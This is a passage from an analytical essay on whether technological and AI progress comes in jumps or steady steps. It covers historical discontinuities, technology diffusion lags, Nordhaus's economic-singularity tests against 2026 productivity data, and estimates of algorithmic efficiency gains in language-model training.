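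The size of a jump can also depend heavily on the shape of the trend that researchers assume. The best example is the *Great Eastern*, Isambard Kingdom Brunel's passenger ship, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was some 400 years ahead of the trend in the Royal Navy's largest warships if that trend is assumed to be linear or exponential. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, the kind of curve that Roodman fitted to world output, and this one reached infinite size in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

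The *Great Eastern* is a rare case of someone building what a hyperbolic trend seemed to imply, just before the trend failed. The ship never filled its holds, lost money for years and ended up laying telegraph cables, including the transatlantic cable of 1866. Shipbuilders took about forty years to build anything larger. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), a summary of the study by one of its researchers, raises the possibility that the forces behind the trend pushed shipbuilders up the curve until they hit some unmet constraint.

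### How steady progress produces a jump

Most of the jump in Atlantic crossing speed in 1919, when an aircraft took the record from ships, came from steady improvements in aircraft that the record didn't show because earlier aircraft couldn't fly that far. Ships had held the record for centuries, and passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' first aircraft reached about 30 miles per hour in 1903, and the fastest liners didn't average that speed until 1909. If it could have flown the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic, it would have beaten the ships' trend by about six years. Even that overstates its lead, because it compares the aircraft's top speed with the liners' average speed.

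Early aircraft could fly only a few hundred feet, so they didn't enter the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing. Their speed and range improved together for sixteen years before John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed without stopping. They took about 16 hours and averaged 106 knots, around four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts puts that jump at 351 years of progress at the earlier rate, which implies that ships had been gaining only about a knot every four years.

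A jump of this kind generally requires a new technology that improves faster than the old one but must cross a threshold before its performance counts. The longer it takes to cross the threshold, the further ahead of the old technology it is when it does. A forecaster could have seen the jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings coming by tracking the range of aircraft, but would have had no warning from crossing speeds alone.

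The intercontinental missile is an even clearer case, because physics set the size of the jump. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to start fast enough to coast to its target. The shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, while the record for crossing the Atlantic in 1957 was 288 knots, set by an airliner in 1945. The first missile to cross was therefore bound to break the record by a huge margin. Grace argues that anyone watching both trends could have predicted this.

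Nuclear weapons are different, because there was no earlier, weaker version to track. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki had about 4,500 times TNT's power. In *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, Grace (2015) counts fewer than two doublings in the 1,100 years before nuclear weapons, then more than eleven at once. At the earlier rate, that jump equals about 6,000 years of progress, close to the later figure in the table. On a straight-line trend, the same bomb would be about three million years early.

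Several factors combined in the case of nuclear weapons. Fission was a newly discovered source of energy, far denser than any chemical reaction. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. There was also a threshold, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, but no one could have forecast it from a trend in smaller nuclear explosions. The warning had to come from physics, and it came only a few years before the weapon. However, the bomb was not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion, so AI Impacts found no definite jump on that measure.

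Demand can produce a jump too. The German army's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles high, while the previous record for a gun that AI Impacts knew of was about one mile. The gun was inaccurate and carried a small payload, and its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it was worth building. The *Great Eastern* may be similar, since Brunel seems to have built it largely because he thought it was a good idea.

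### Breakthroughs that left no step

Many celebrated inventions barely changed existing trends. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths, which fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using it widely. It doesn't seem to have been much more effective than the previous drug, but it was far less unpleasant to take. AI Impacts estimates, from poor data, that Eli Whitney's cotton gin was equal to 10 to 25 years of progress. Two obscure gins from earlier in the century may have been much bigger advances.

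High-temperature superconductors show that a breakthrough and a jump in performance can be separate events. Physicists thought the standard theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found it at around that temperature in a ceramic, a class of material that physicists had not expected to work. This breakthrough won a Nobel Prize but raised the temperature record only modestly. The big jump, to over 90 kelvin, came a year later from a related ceramic. The first discovery would have given a forecaster who followed the field a little warning of that jump.

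The study's AI records are smooth by its standards. The best chess program's rating, as measured by a Swedish association of computer-chess enthusiasts, never jumped by more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. The trend is so even that a 2008 rating four years ahead of it stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was also only a few years ahead of the trend.

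AlexNet was nevertheless a breakthrough by ordinary standards, because it persuaded researchers to take up deep learning. The best error rate in the contest had fallen from about 28% in 2010 to 26% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16% in 2012, roughly four years of progress in one. Two earlier contests are a very short trend to measure against, and a ten-year threshold is too coarse for a field that moves this fast. Many current AGI forecasts look less than ten years ahead, so a jump worth three or four years of progress would matter a great deal for them.

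Both AI records also measure performance on a single, well-defined task. Across the study, records for narrow product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, against 0.7 for all other records. Measures closer to a technology's overall purpose jumped less. A new AI model may therefore improve suddenly on one test while its general usefulness rises steadily. But AI Impacts had only three measures of overall value, all based on poor data, so the evidence that overall value rises smoothly is weak.

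### Changes of pace

Jumps often came with a lasting change in speed. Fifteen of the 38 records had a fairly sharp change in their growth rate at some point, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace says this was a quick observation that needs checking. Still, some of the changes are enormous:

| Record | Pace before | Pace after |
|---|---|---|
| Highest temperature of superconduction | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
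| Land speed, with jet-propelled cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
| Airspeed, from 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Intensity of artificial light, from the 1940s | About 0.5% a year | About 90% a year |
| Books produced, after the printing press | Doubling in 104 years | Doubling in 43 years |

Part of the link between jumps and faster progress comes from the method itself. If a new technology improves ten times as fast as the old one, its first record after a gap of a few years will probably be well above the old trend, so the method will count it as a discontinuity. Forecasters can still use the link, because after a real jump the old growth rate is a poor guide and progress may be much faster.

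A new pace can also end abruptly, as it did with the pyramids. Builders took seven thousand years to get from 5-metre structures to 13-metre ones. Djoser's pyramid then reached 62.5 metres, and within about a century the Egyptians had built four more record-breaking pyramids, the last of them 146.5 metres tall. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

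Most of the jumps in the study came after 1800, but this may not show acceleration, because earlier records are sparse and a jump can't show up clearly without good data on either side of it. In the better-documented period since 1800, Grace found no obvious increase in how often jumps happened. Seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960.

### Acceleration, bursts and rising difficulty

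These results count most against the view that breakthroughs are accelerating. Major innovations did become more frequent, but their rate took 70 to 140 years to double. World population also grew by roughly 0.8% a year between 1764 and 1976, so most of the increase in de Groot and Franses's series could have come from having more people to invent things. Huebner's figures, from a different list, show innovations per person declining after 1873. The evidence better supports the idea that growth rates rise, since many of AI Impacts' records did speed up. They mostly did so when a new technology took over, rather than gradually.

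The view that progress comes in bursts fits the performance records better. The records show long stretches at one pace followed by a sudden change to another, which is close to the pattern described by Mokyr and by Anderson and Tushman. But the clustering tests don't support the idea that a burst in one area of technology sets off bursts elsewhere, or that a long quiet period means one is due. Jumps equal to a century of progress are also rare. At AI Impacts' average rate, a given record has about a 1% chance of one in any decade, and that rate comes from records chosen because they seemed to contain jumps.

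The lists of innovations are also consistent with breakthroughs getting harder to make. If the arrival rate had kept growing by 1% a year since the 1930s, it would have a little more than doubled by now, while Bloom and his colleagues estimate that effective research effort in the United States grew 23-fold. The comparison is loose because it compares a worldwide list that ends in 1976 with American research spending. Jumps in performance are also consistent with breakthroughs getting harder, because a field that needs more and more effort for each gain can still improve suddenly when researchers find a new method, as superconductivity did after 75 years of slow progress.

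## Whether applications can speed up when breakthroughs do not

The rate of major innovations took 70 to 140 years to double, which is too slow for most people to notice. The number of new products people use could still have grown much faster, because a breakthrough affects most people only when somebody turns it into something cheap and useful. If people get better at that work, technology can change daily life faster and faster even if breakthroughs arrive at a steady rate.

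### New uses for old ideas

The economist Martin Weitzman's 1998 paper *Recombinant Growth* gives one reason to expect applications to speed up even when breakthroughs do not. Inventors often combine old ideas to make new ones, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. An inventor can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs from n ideas, so 10 ideas give 45 pairs and 40 give 780. The eleventh breakthrough adds 10 new pairs, and the forty-first adds 40.

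If breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate, each one opens up more possible applications than the last, though the number of possible applications grows by a smaller percentage each time. Weitzman's model also adds each successful combination to the stock of ideas. If every pair worked, 4 ideas would become 10, then 49, then 1,180. But developing and testing each pair takes money, and in the model there are soon more possible combinations than a society can afford to test. Growth then settles at a rate that depends on how much the society spends on testing.

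Old ideas also get cheaper as companies gain practice in producing them. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an airframe fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Many other products have followed the same pattern at different rates:

unit cost = cost of the first unit × N^(−b)

N is the total number built so far, and b is about 0.32 when costs fall by 20% each time N doubles. Lower costs attract more buyers, their purchases raise N, and costs fall again without a new breakthrough.

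This loop speeds up only if buyers respond strongly to price. Suppose a 1% price cut raises sales by ε%. The growth rate of N is then proportional to N^(bε − 1), which rises over time only if bε is above 1. With b at 0.32, a 1% price cut would have to raise sales by more than about 3.1% for growth to speed up. If buyers respond less, growth slows unless higher incomes or new uses bring in more buyers. Even if they respond more, sales stop accelerating once most people who want the product have it.

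### When the diffusion lag shrinks

Applications can also come faster because the diffusion lag gets shorter. Suppose a breakthrough comes every 20 years, the first takes 40 years to reach wide use, and each later one takes 10 years less than the one before. Until the lag reaches zero, a breakthrough will reach wide use every 10 years.

| Year of breakthrough | Diffusion lag | Year of wide use | Years since the last technology reached wide use |
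|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | – |
| 20 | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| 40 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| 60 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| 80 | 0 | 80 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 120 | 0 | 120 | 20 |

From year 40 to year 80, a technology reaches wide use every 10 years, twice as often as breakthroughs occur. Someone who counted only widely used technologies would wrongly conclude that inventors were working twice as fast. After year 80 the lag cannot shrink any more, so technologies again reach wide use every 20 years.

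In general, if the lag falls by d years for every year that passes between breakthroughs, technologies reach wide use 1/(1 − d) times as often as breakthroughs arrive. In the example, d is 0.5, so technologies reach wide use twice as often.

The speed-up is temporary because it uses up a backlog. At year 40, the breakthroughs of years 20 and 40 have not yet reached wide use. If the lag is eliminated, five technologies reach wide use between years 40 and 80, compared with three if it stays at 40 years.

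A lag that halves each time may be more realistic. With lags of 40, 20, 10 and 5 years, wide use would come at years 40, 40, 50 and 65. Most of the speed-up would come at the start, and the intervals between these dates would then lengthen towards 20 years.

### How long technologies have taken to spread

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David studied how slowly American factories adopted electric motors. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not supply half until about 1920.

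Factory owners had good reasons to wait. At first many replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines, so they gained little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let managers arrange machines in the order of the work and use lighter, single-storey buildings. That often required building a new factory while the old one still worked. American manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, some forty years after Edison's power station opened.

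Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured lags much more widely in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), which covers 15 technologies and 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag shrank by about 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. That puts d at 0.43, close to the 0.5 in the worked example. At that rate, technologies would arrive in a country about 1.75 times as often as they were invented, and a 45-year lag would disappear in about a century.

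The sample may exaggerate the trend. It includes only technologies that have already spread, so a technology that takes sixty years to spread can appear if it was invented in 1850 but not yet if it was invented in 1990. Comin and Hobijn also measure the lag only until a country starts to use a technology, which can be long before most people there use it. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poor countries' adoption lags had moved closer to those of rich countries, but the gap in how heavily the two groups used the technologies had widened.

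Silverberg describes an argument by the economists Carlota Perez, Christopher Freeman and Francisco Louçã that a new technology spreads fully only when laws, labour relations and attitudes suit it. These conditions can change late and in jumps, so a forecaster shouldn't expect the lag to shrink as smoothly as it does in the table.

### How fast generative AI has spread

Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did at a similar age. Alexander Bick and his colleagues surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 and found that about 55% used it in August 2025, less than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. About 20% used the personal computer and about 30% used the internet three years after their mass-market debuts.

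Estimates of generative AI use vary with the survey and the question. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly, reports that Jon Hartley and his colleagues put usage at roughly 30% at the end of 2024 and 36% a year later. It also reports that only about 13% of working-age adults used generative AI every day. Generative AI use accounted for 4.1% of all working hours in late 2024 and 5.7% by mid-2025, mostly on separate tasks such as drafting text or looking things up.

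The diffusion lag for generative AI therefore depends heavily on what counts as wide use. If it means a third of adults have tried the technology, the lag was about seven or eight years, counting from 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer. If it means the technology does a large share of the work, the lag had not ended by mid-2025. Electrification in David's factories would also have looked well advanced if measured by the number of plants with a motor.

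People could take up chatbots quickly because they already had phones, computers and internet connections. Firms that need to reorganise their work take longer. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with one sector that makes AI and another that uses it. AI helps the first sector make better AI, so its price keeps falling. Firms in the second sector get the full benefit only after redesigning jobs and procedures, so the gap between what AI could do for them and what it does can widen for years.

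Some of that work has begun. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* described AI adoption as limited but rising, mainly in the technology sector, with early signs of benefit at a few large firms in other sectors.

### How growth could explode at a steady rate of innovation

If applications speed up enough, economic growth should eventually rise. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus works out when this would happen. He estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. We can infer little about the whole economy from that alone, because production also needs labour, energy and materials, and people need goods that software can't replace, such as food.

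The effect of cheaper computing depends on how easily firms can use information in place of those other inputs. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, firms buy so much more computing as its price falls that it takes a growing share of their costs. If it is below 1, computing's share shrinks towards zero, and further improvements in computing hardly affect the economy.

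Nordhaus's growth equation shows why the share matters. In words, it is

output growth = α × (technology growth + capital growth) + (1 − α) × labour growth

where α is capital's share of income. Suppose that technology improves by 10% a year, capital grows by 5% and the workforce stays the same size. Output then grows by 5% a year if α is a third, but by 12% if α is 0.8. The extra output pays for more capital, which raises growth again.

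Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and information technology that improves by 10% every year. Growth became extremely fast after about 70 years. By year 80 wages were rising by 200% a year, although nearly all income went to the owners of capital. As Robin Hanson pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias, growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. Application alone causes the speed-up, as firms shift more and more production to the input that improves fastest.

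### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus circulated the paper in 2015, and a journal published it in 2021. He defined the singularity as growth of more than 20% a year and looked for six signs in the data that the United States was on such a path. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), a set of twelve indicators updated monthly, keeps three of the six and drops the others.

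| Sign of a coming singularity | Nordhaus's result, 2017 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Faster productivity growth | Failed: growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | No break from recent levels |
| Rising share of income for capital | Passed, but at least 80 years from the singularity | Still rising |
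| Rising ratio of capital to output | Failed: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Dropped because it could move either way |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Passed, but more than 100 years from the singularity | Still rising |
| Unmeasured gains that appear as productivity growth outside the technology industries | Failed: no broad rise | Dropped as too hard to measure |

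Productivity growth is the most direct of these tests. Nordhaus used total factor productivity, the same measure as Bloom and his colleagues. The test for unmeasured gains addresses an objection from Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, that official statistics miss much of Silicon Valley's contribution. If other industries were getting much better computers than the statistics record, their productivity should appear to rise without explanation. Nordhaus found no general rise like this.

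The failed test on capital and output is weaker evidence. Nordhaus expected the ratio of capital to output to rise before a singularity. The Stanford economists argue that machines that produced ever more output would eventually push the ratio down, so a falling ratio isn't clear evidence for or against an approaching singularity.

The two tests that passed put rapid growth far in the future. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth reached 20% a year when capital's share of income passed 80%. That share had risen by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that rate, it would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years.

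Nordhaus found no sign of acceleration in consumer spending either when he compared prices and spending in 89 categories from 1929 to 2012. When a product's price fell quickly, its share of spending tended to fall slightly. People spent most of what they saved on other things, many of which were improving slowly. He estimated that this shift reduced growth in consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

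In July 2026 the Stanford economists found "no decisive evidence" of transformation. They rated two of their twelve indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. The neutral indicators included output, total factor productivity and output per hour.

The economists simulate what each indicator would have done if its trend had stopped in 2010, and they call the evidence "strong" when the real figure is higher than at least 95% of the simulations. A share that keeps rising at its old pace will therefore eventually count as strong evidence. Both indicators with strong evidence were continuing a long upward trend.

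### Productivity in late 2026

US output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

That is a real improvement on the 2010s but not fast by historical standards. The average since 1947 is 2.1% a year, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Estimates for single quarters are also unreliable. The bureau first put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4% and later revised it to 2.1%.

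Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, is more optimistic. Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that productivity grew by roughly 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the past decade. The bureau's annual figure for 2025 is 2.1%. Brynjolfsson thinks the economy is moving from a phase of investment in AI to a "harvest phase", much as factories gained from electricity only after they had reorganised.

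In CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Philip Luck argues instead that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and later let the surplus shrink, which raised output per hour without any new technology. Growth in hours later slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus labour. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries slowed their growth in hours or which became more productive. Adjusted for how hard firms were working their staff and equipment, total factor productivity grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026.

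Luck's explanation fits the timing well, since much of the pickup came before AI was in wide use. His industry evidence is less informative about AI because it ends in 2024, when workers used generative AI for about 4% of their working hours. He acknowledges that this evidence rules out only effects large enough to show up across whole industries by then.

AI's effect on productivity would be hard to see. Roughly, if AI made people 30% more productive in the 5.7% of working hours that involved it in mid-2025, output per hour across the economy would have been about 1.7% higher. That is about 0.6 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release, which is nearly as large as the whole improvement in productivity growth since the 2010s, but small enough that a change in hiring could hide it or produce a similar change.

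### Labour's share of income

Workers' share of income has fallen to record lows. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 53.0% of nonfarm output, the lowest since its figures began in 1947. A Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, instead measures employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, which fell from a peak of about 58% in 1970 to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026.

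Nordhaus's model predicts such a decline on the way to a singularity, but this one began long before modern AI. Economists also blame foreign competition, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the growth of very large, productive firms. Part of the fall in the second measure comes from how income is classified, because partners in many law firms and hedge funds receive their pay as profits.

Heavy investment in AI may be helping to lower labour's share of income before most of the economy has learned to apply the technology. Pre-tax domestic profits reached a record 13.2% of domestic income, against an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic, and technology companies earned an unusually large part of them. These companies employ few people, and many of them profit from building and selling AI systems. Bontadini and colleagues warn that national figures on income shares mostly reflect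 a handful of leading AI firms.

The record low hardly changes Nordhaus's forecast. Capital's share is now 47% by the bureau's measure, and if it rose 0.47 percentage points a year it would reach 80% in the 2090s. But a straight line may be a poor guide, because in his model the ratio of capital's share to labour's grows in proportion to effective capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution.

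To move from 47:53 to 80:20, that ratio must rise 4.5-fold. At an elasticity of 1.25, this takes a 1,900-fold increase in effective capital per worker, or about eleven doublings. That would take 54 years at one doubling every five years, and 22 years at one every two years. At an elasticity of 1.5, a 92-fold increase is enough. These times are probably too short, since the formula assumes that all capital improves as computers do, but they depend heavily on the elasticity, which economists can't measure precisely.

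Productivity figures may also give little warning. Nordhaus notes that cutting an airliner's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while cutting it to none raises it without limit. As long as AI still needs a person for some part of most jobs, its effect on output per hour could look like ordinary growth.

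## What has driven progress in AI since 2012

AI has a much shorter history than the economy, but researchers have measured its progress more closely. Since AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, companies have trained AI systems with far more compute. They have also found training methods that reach the same performance with less compute. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less compute.

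In 2024 Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, and several colleagues made the best-known estimate of this saving for language models. They compared hundreds of past models and concluded that training methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with the compute needed for a given level of performance halving about every eight months. Moore's law, by comparison, gives a 32-fold improvement in ten years. The compute that developers used grew even more, about ten-million-fold.

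A steady 22,000-fold gain looks like the result of many people making small improvements, but it could also come from a few discoveries whose value kept growing.

### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gain to particular discoveries. They replaced one component at a time in a small modern Transformer with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. The components included the procedure that adjusts the model during training, the method for tracking word order, and the steps that keep the model's internal numbers from growing too large or too small.

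Most of these improvements saved less than half the compute, and some saved almost nothing. Their benefits also overlapped. To include the gain from the Transformer itself, the researchers compared the modern model with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the older design that reads text one word at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold saving in compute over the LSTM, but the actual saving was only 7.9-fold.

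They used estimates from other studies for improvements they had not tested. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, roughly halve the compute needed. Better ways to split text into units reduce it by a factor of about 1.6, and better data by a factor of about three. Combined with the improvements they had tested, these gave a gain of about 76 times, roughly 1/290 of the 22,000-fold gain to be explained.

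### Two improvements that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues suspected that the missing gain appears only in large models. They looked for scale-dependent innovations, meaning improvements in training methods whose benefit grows with the compute used. To find them, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted this equation to each design:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word, C is the compute used in training, and A is a constant. No model can get the loss below about 1.9, because text is never fully predictable. The measured α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss fell faster as compute rose.

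Setting the two losses equal gives a Transformer saving proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so each tenfold rise in compute nearly doubles the saving. The saving was 7.9-fold when prediction was fairly poor and 29-fold when it was better. The extrapolated saving is 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, and 352-fold at about 10^22 arithmetic operations, the typical amount for a notable model in 2023.

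The other scale-dependent innovation corrected earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended that developers put most of any extra compute into larger models. Two years later a DeepMind team found that developers should increase model size and training data about equally, a rule now known as Chinchilla scaling. With a hundred times more compute, a developer who followed the OpenAI advice would train a model 29 times larger on 3.5 times as much data. Under Chinchilla scaling, both would grow about tenfold. The choice hardly mattered at the scales OpenAI had tested, but it mattered more as budgets grew.

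Because the gains multiply one another, the researchers compared them on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to counting doublings:

| Change | Saving in compute at 2023 budgets | Doublings | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Rebalancing data against model size | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
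| Total | about 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and rebalancing, account for 88% of the gain on this scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in training methods has been "more punctuated" than a smooth trend suggests, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. This is close to the view that progress comes in bursts, but only one of the two changes was a breakthrough. The Transformer opened a new line of work, and rebalancing was a better way to apply it.

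### From small models to large ones

The experiments were tiny by industry standards. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and the final runs took three days on eight graphics chips. The LSTM results stop below 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figures come from extending the trend by about five powers of ten. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

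Small errors in α become very large over such a distance. When the researchers made the gap between the two values of α 25% wider or narrower, keeping the fit anchored to their measurements, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. The split is more robust than the total, since the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every variation they tried.

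The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, but very few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might let an LSTM scale well enough to narrow the gap.

Ho accepts much of the argument despite the extrapolation, and now thinks almost all existing estimates of software progress were misleading, including one of his own. He points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 do not look very different in design, though they were released almost six years apart. If training as a whole became ten times more efficient each year, as he thinks likely, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. He doubts that changes in architecture could explain so much, and he gives at least as much weight to better data.

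### How much came from better data

Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict text from one fixed collection, so their experiments could not detect the benefit of choosing better training text. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the gain came from better training text. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on random web pages with little filtering. The developers of Qwen3, a later Chinese model, trained it on vast quantities of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions designed to raise its benchmark scores.

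Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models using combinations of seven published recipes for building a model and seven public collections of training text, chosen to represent the years 2019 to 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a training scale of 10^19 operations, six years of better data reduced the compute needed for the same performance 12-fold, and six years of better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

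Their period begins after the switch to Transformers, so the small gain from recipes agrees well with Gundlach's result that later design changes saved little compute. But Patel and Han doubt that the recipes are unimportant. Large training runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory, and much research on model design has gone into preventing that. This work makes huge runs possible, a benefit that a measure of compute saved does not capture. They also think that careful data selection may help small models more than large ones, because large models have room to learn from poor text as well as good.

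Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a similar view by combining rough estimates. He thinks improvements to the core learning method since the Transformer have made training perhaps ten times as efficient, a gain of about 30% a year. As a check, he uses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could explain a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, tuning the software to the hardware 2.5, and better data 8. These factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses, and he says he has no experience of training language models.

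The best evidence that progress comes in many small steps is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. Competitors cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speed-up in 82 recorded steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The average step saved about 4%. That two-year gain is larger than Byrnes allows for core learning methods since 2018. However, the contest rewards anything that makes one small task run faster on one kind of machine. Byrnes argues that such tuning can bring large gains over a careless starting point, but that the gains are limited because a program can't use more than 100% of a chip.

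The evidence on training before 2024 therefore suggests that both a breakthrough and many small steps drove AI forward. The breakthrough made additional compute far more valuable, and thousands of people then improved the data and kept ever larger training runs working, mostly by applying existing ideas.

### Measured progress with no new discovery

If a discovery becomes more valuable as compute grows, training methods can appear to improve every year even if nobody discovers anything. Suppose that a discovery halves the compute needed for some level of performance, and that its benefit doubles with each tenfold rise in compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Since 4.1 is 10^0.61, the benefit grows each year by a factor of

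2^0.61 ≈ 1.53

This amounts to 53% progress a year. After five years, compute has grown about 1,160-fold, and the same discovery saves a factor of almost 17 instead of 2. A researcher who compared each year's models with the old method would report rapid, steady algorithmic progress, even though the last new idea came five years earlier.

Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect with real designs. They considered a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models became about 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but they were always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so their yearly improvement by that measure was zero.

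This changes what to expect if companies increase compute more slowly. In the example, effective compute (the amount used multiplied by the saving from the discovery) grows 6.3-fold a year. If growth in compute slowed from 4.1-fold to twofold a year, the saving would rise by only 23% a year instead of 53%, and effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold. A forecaster who treated the 53% as an independent trend would expect 3.1-fold growth. If compute stopped growing, the saving would stop growing too.

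In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), Tillman uses Gundlach's earlier numbers to make a rough comparison of efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in compute. With compute growing as it did, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold, doubling every seven months. With compute held at 10^18 operations, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling every thirteen months, and the Transformer accounts for almost all of that gain.

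Tillman thinks that even this may understate how much depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treated the saving from mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold, but two other studies found that it grows with compute. They disagree about the amount, with one estimating a 7-fold saving at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold saving at only 10^20.

Scale also affects when people can recognise a discovery. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested two groups of improvements on small models. Those that help at any scale cut the compute needed by up to 3.5-fold, while those meant for large models made the smallest ones worse. A laboratory could therefore discard a valuable idea after a small experiment. Tillman adds that larger experiments make such ideas easier to notice, because a 100-fold saving is obvious even if researchers implement the idea badly.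 If so, growth in compute may bring breakthroughs sooner as well as making old ones more valuable.

### Whether AI progress is speeding up

Training efficiency is only one part of AI progress, and publicly measured model capabilities have been improving faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in METR's first estimate. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives estimates for the period between those two.

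| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR in March 2025, for the years since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
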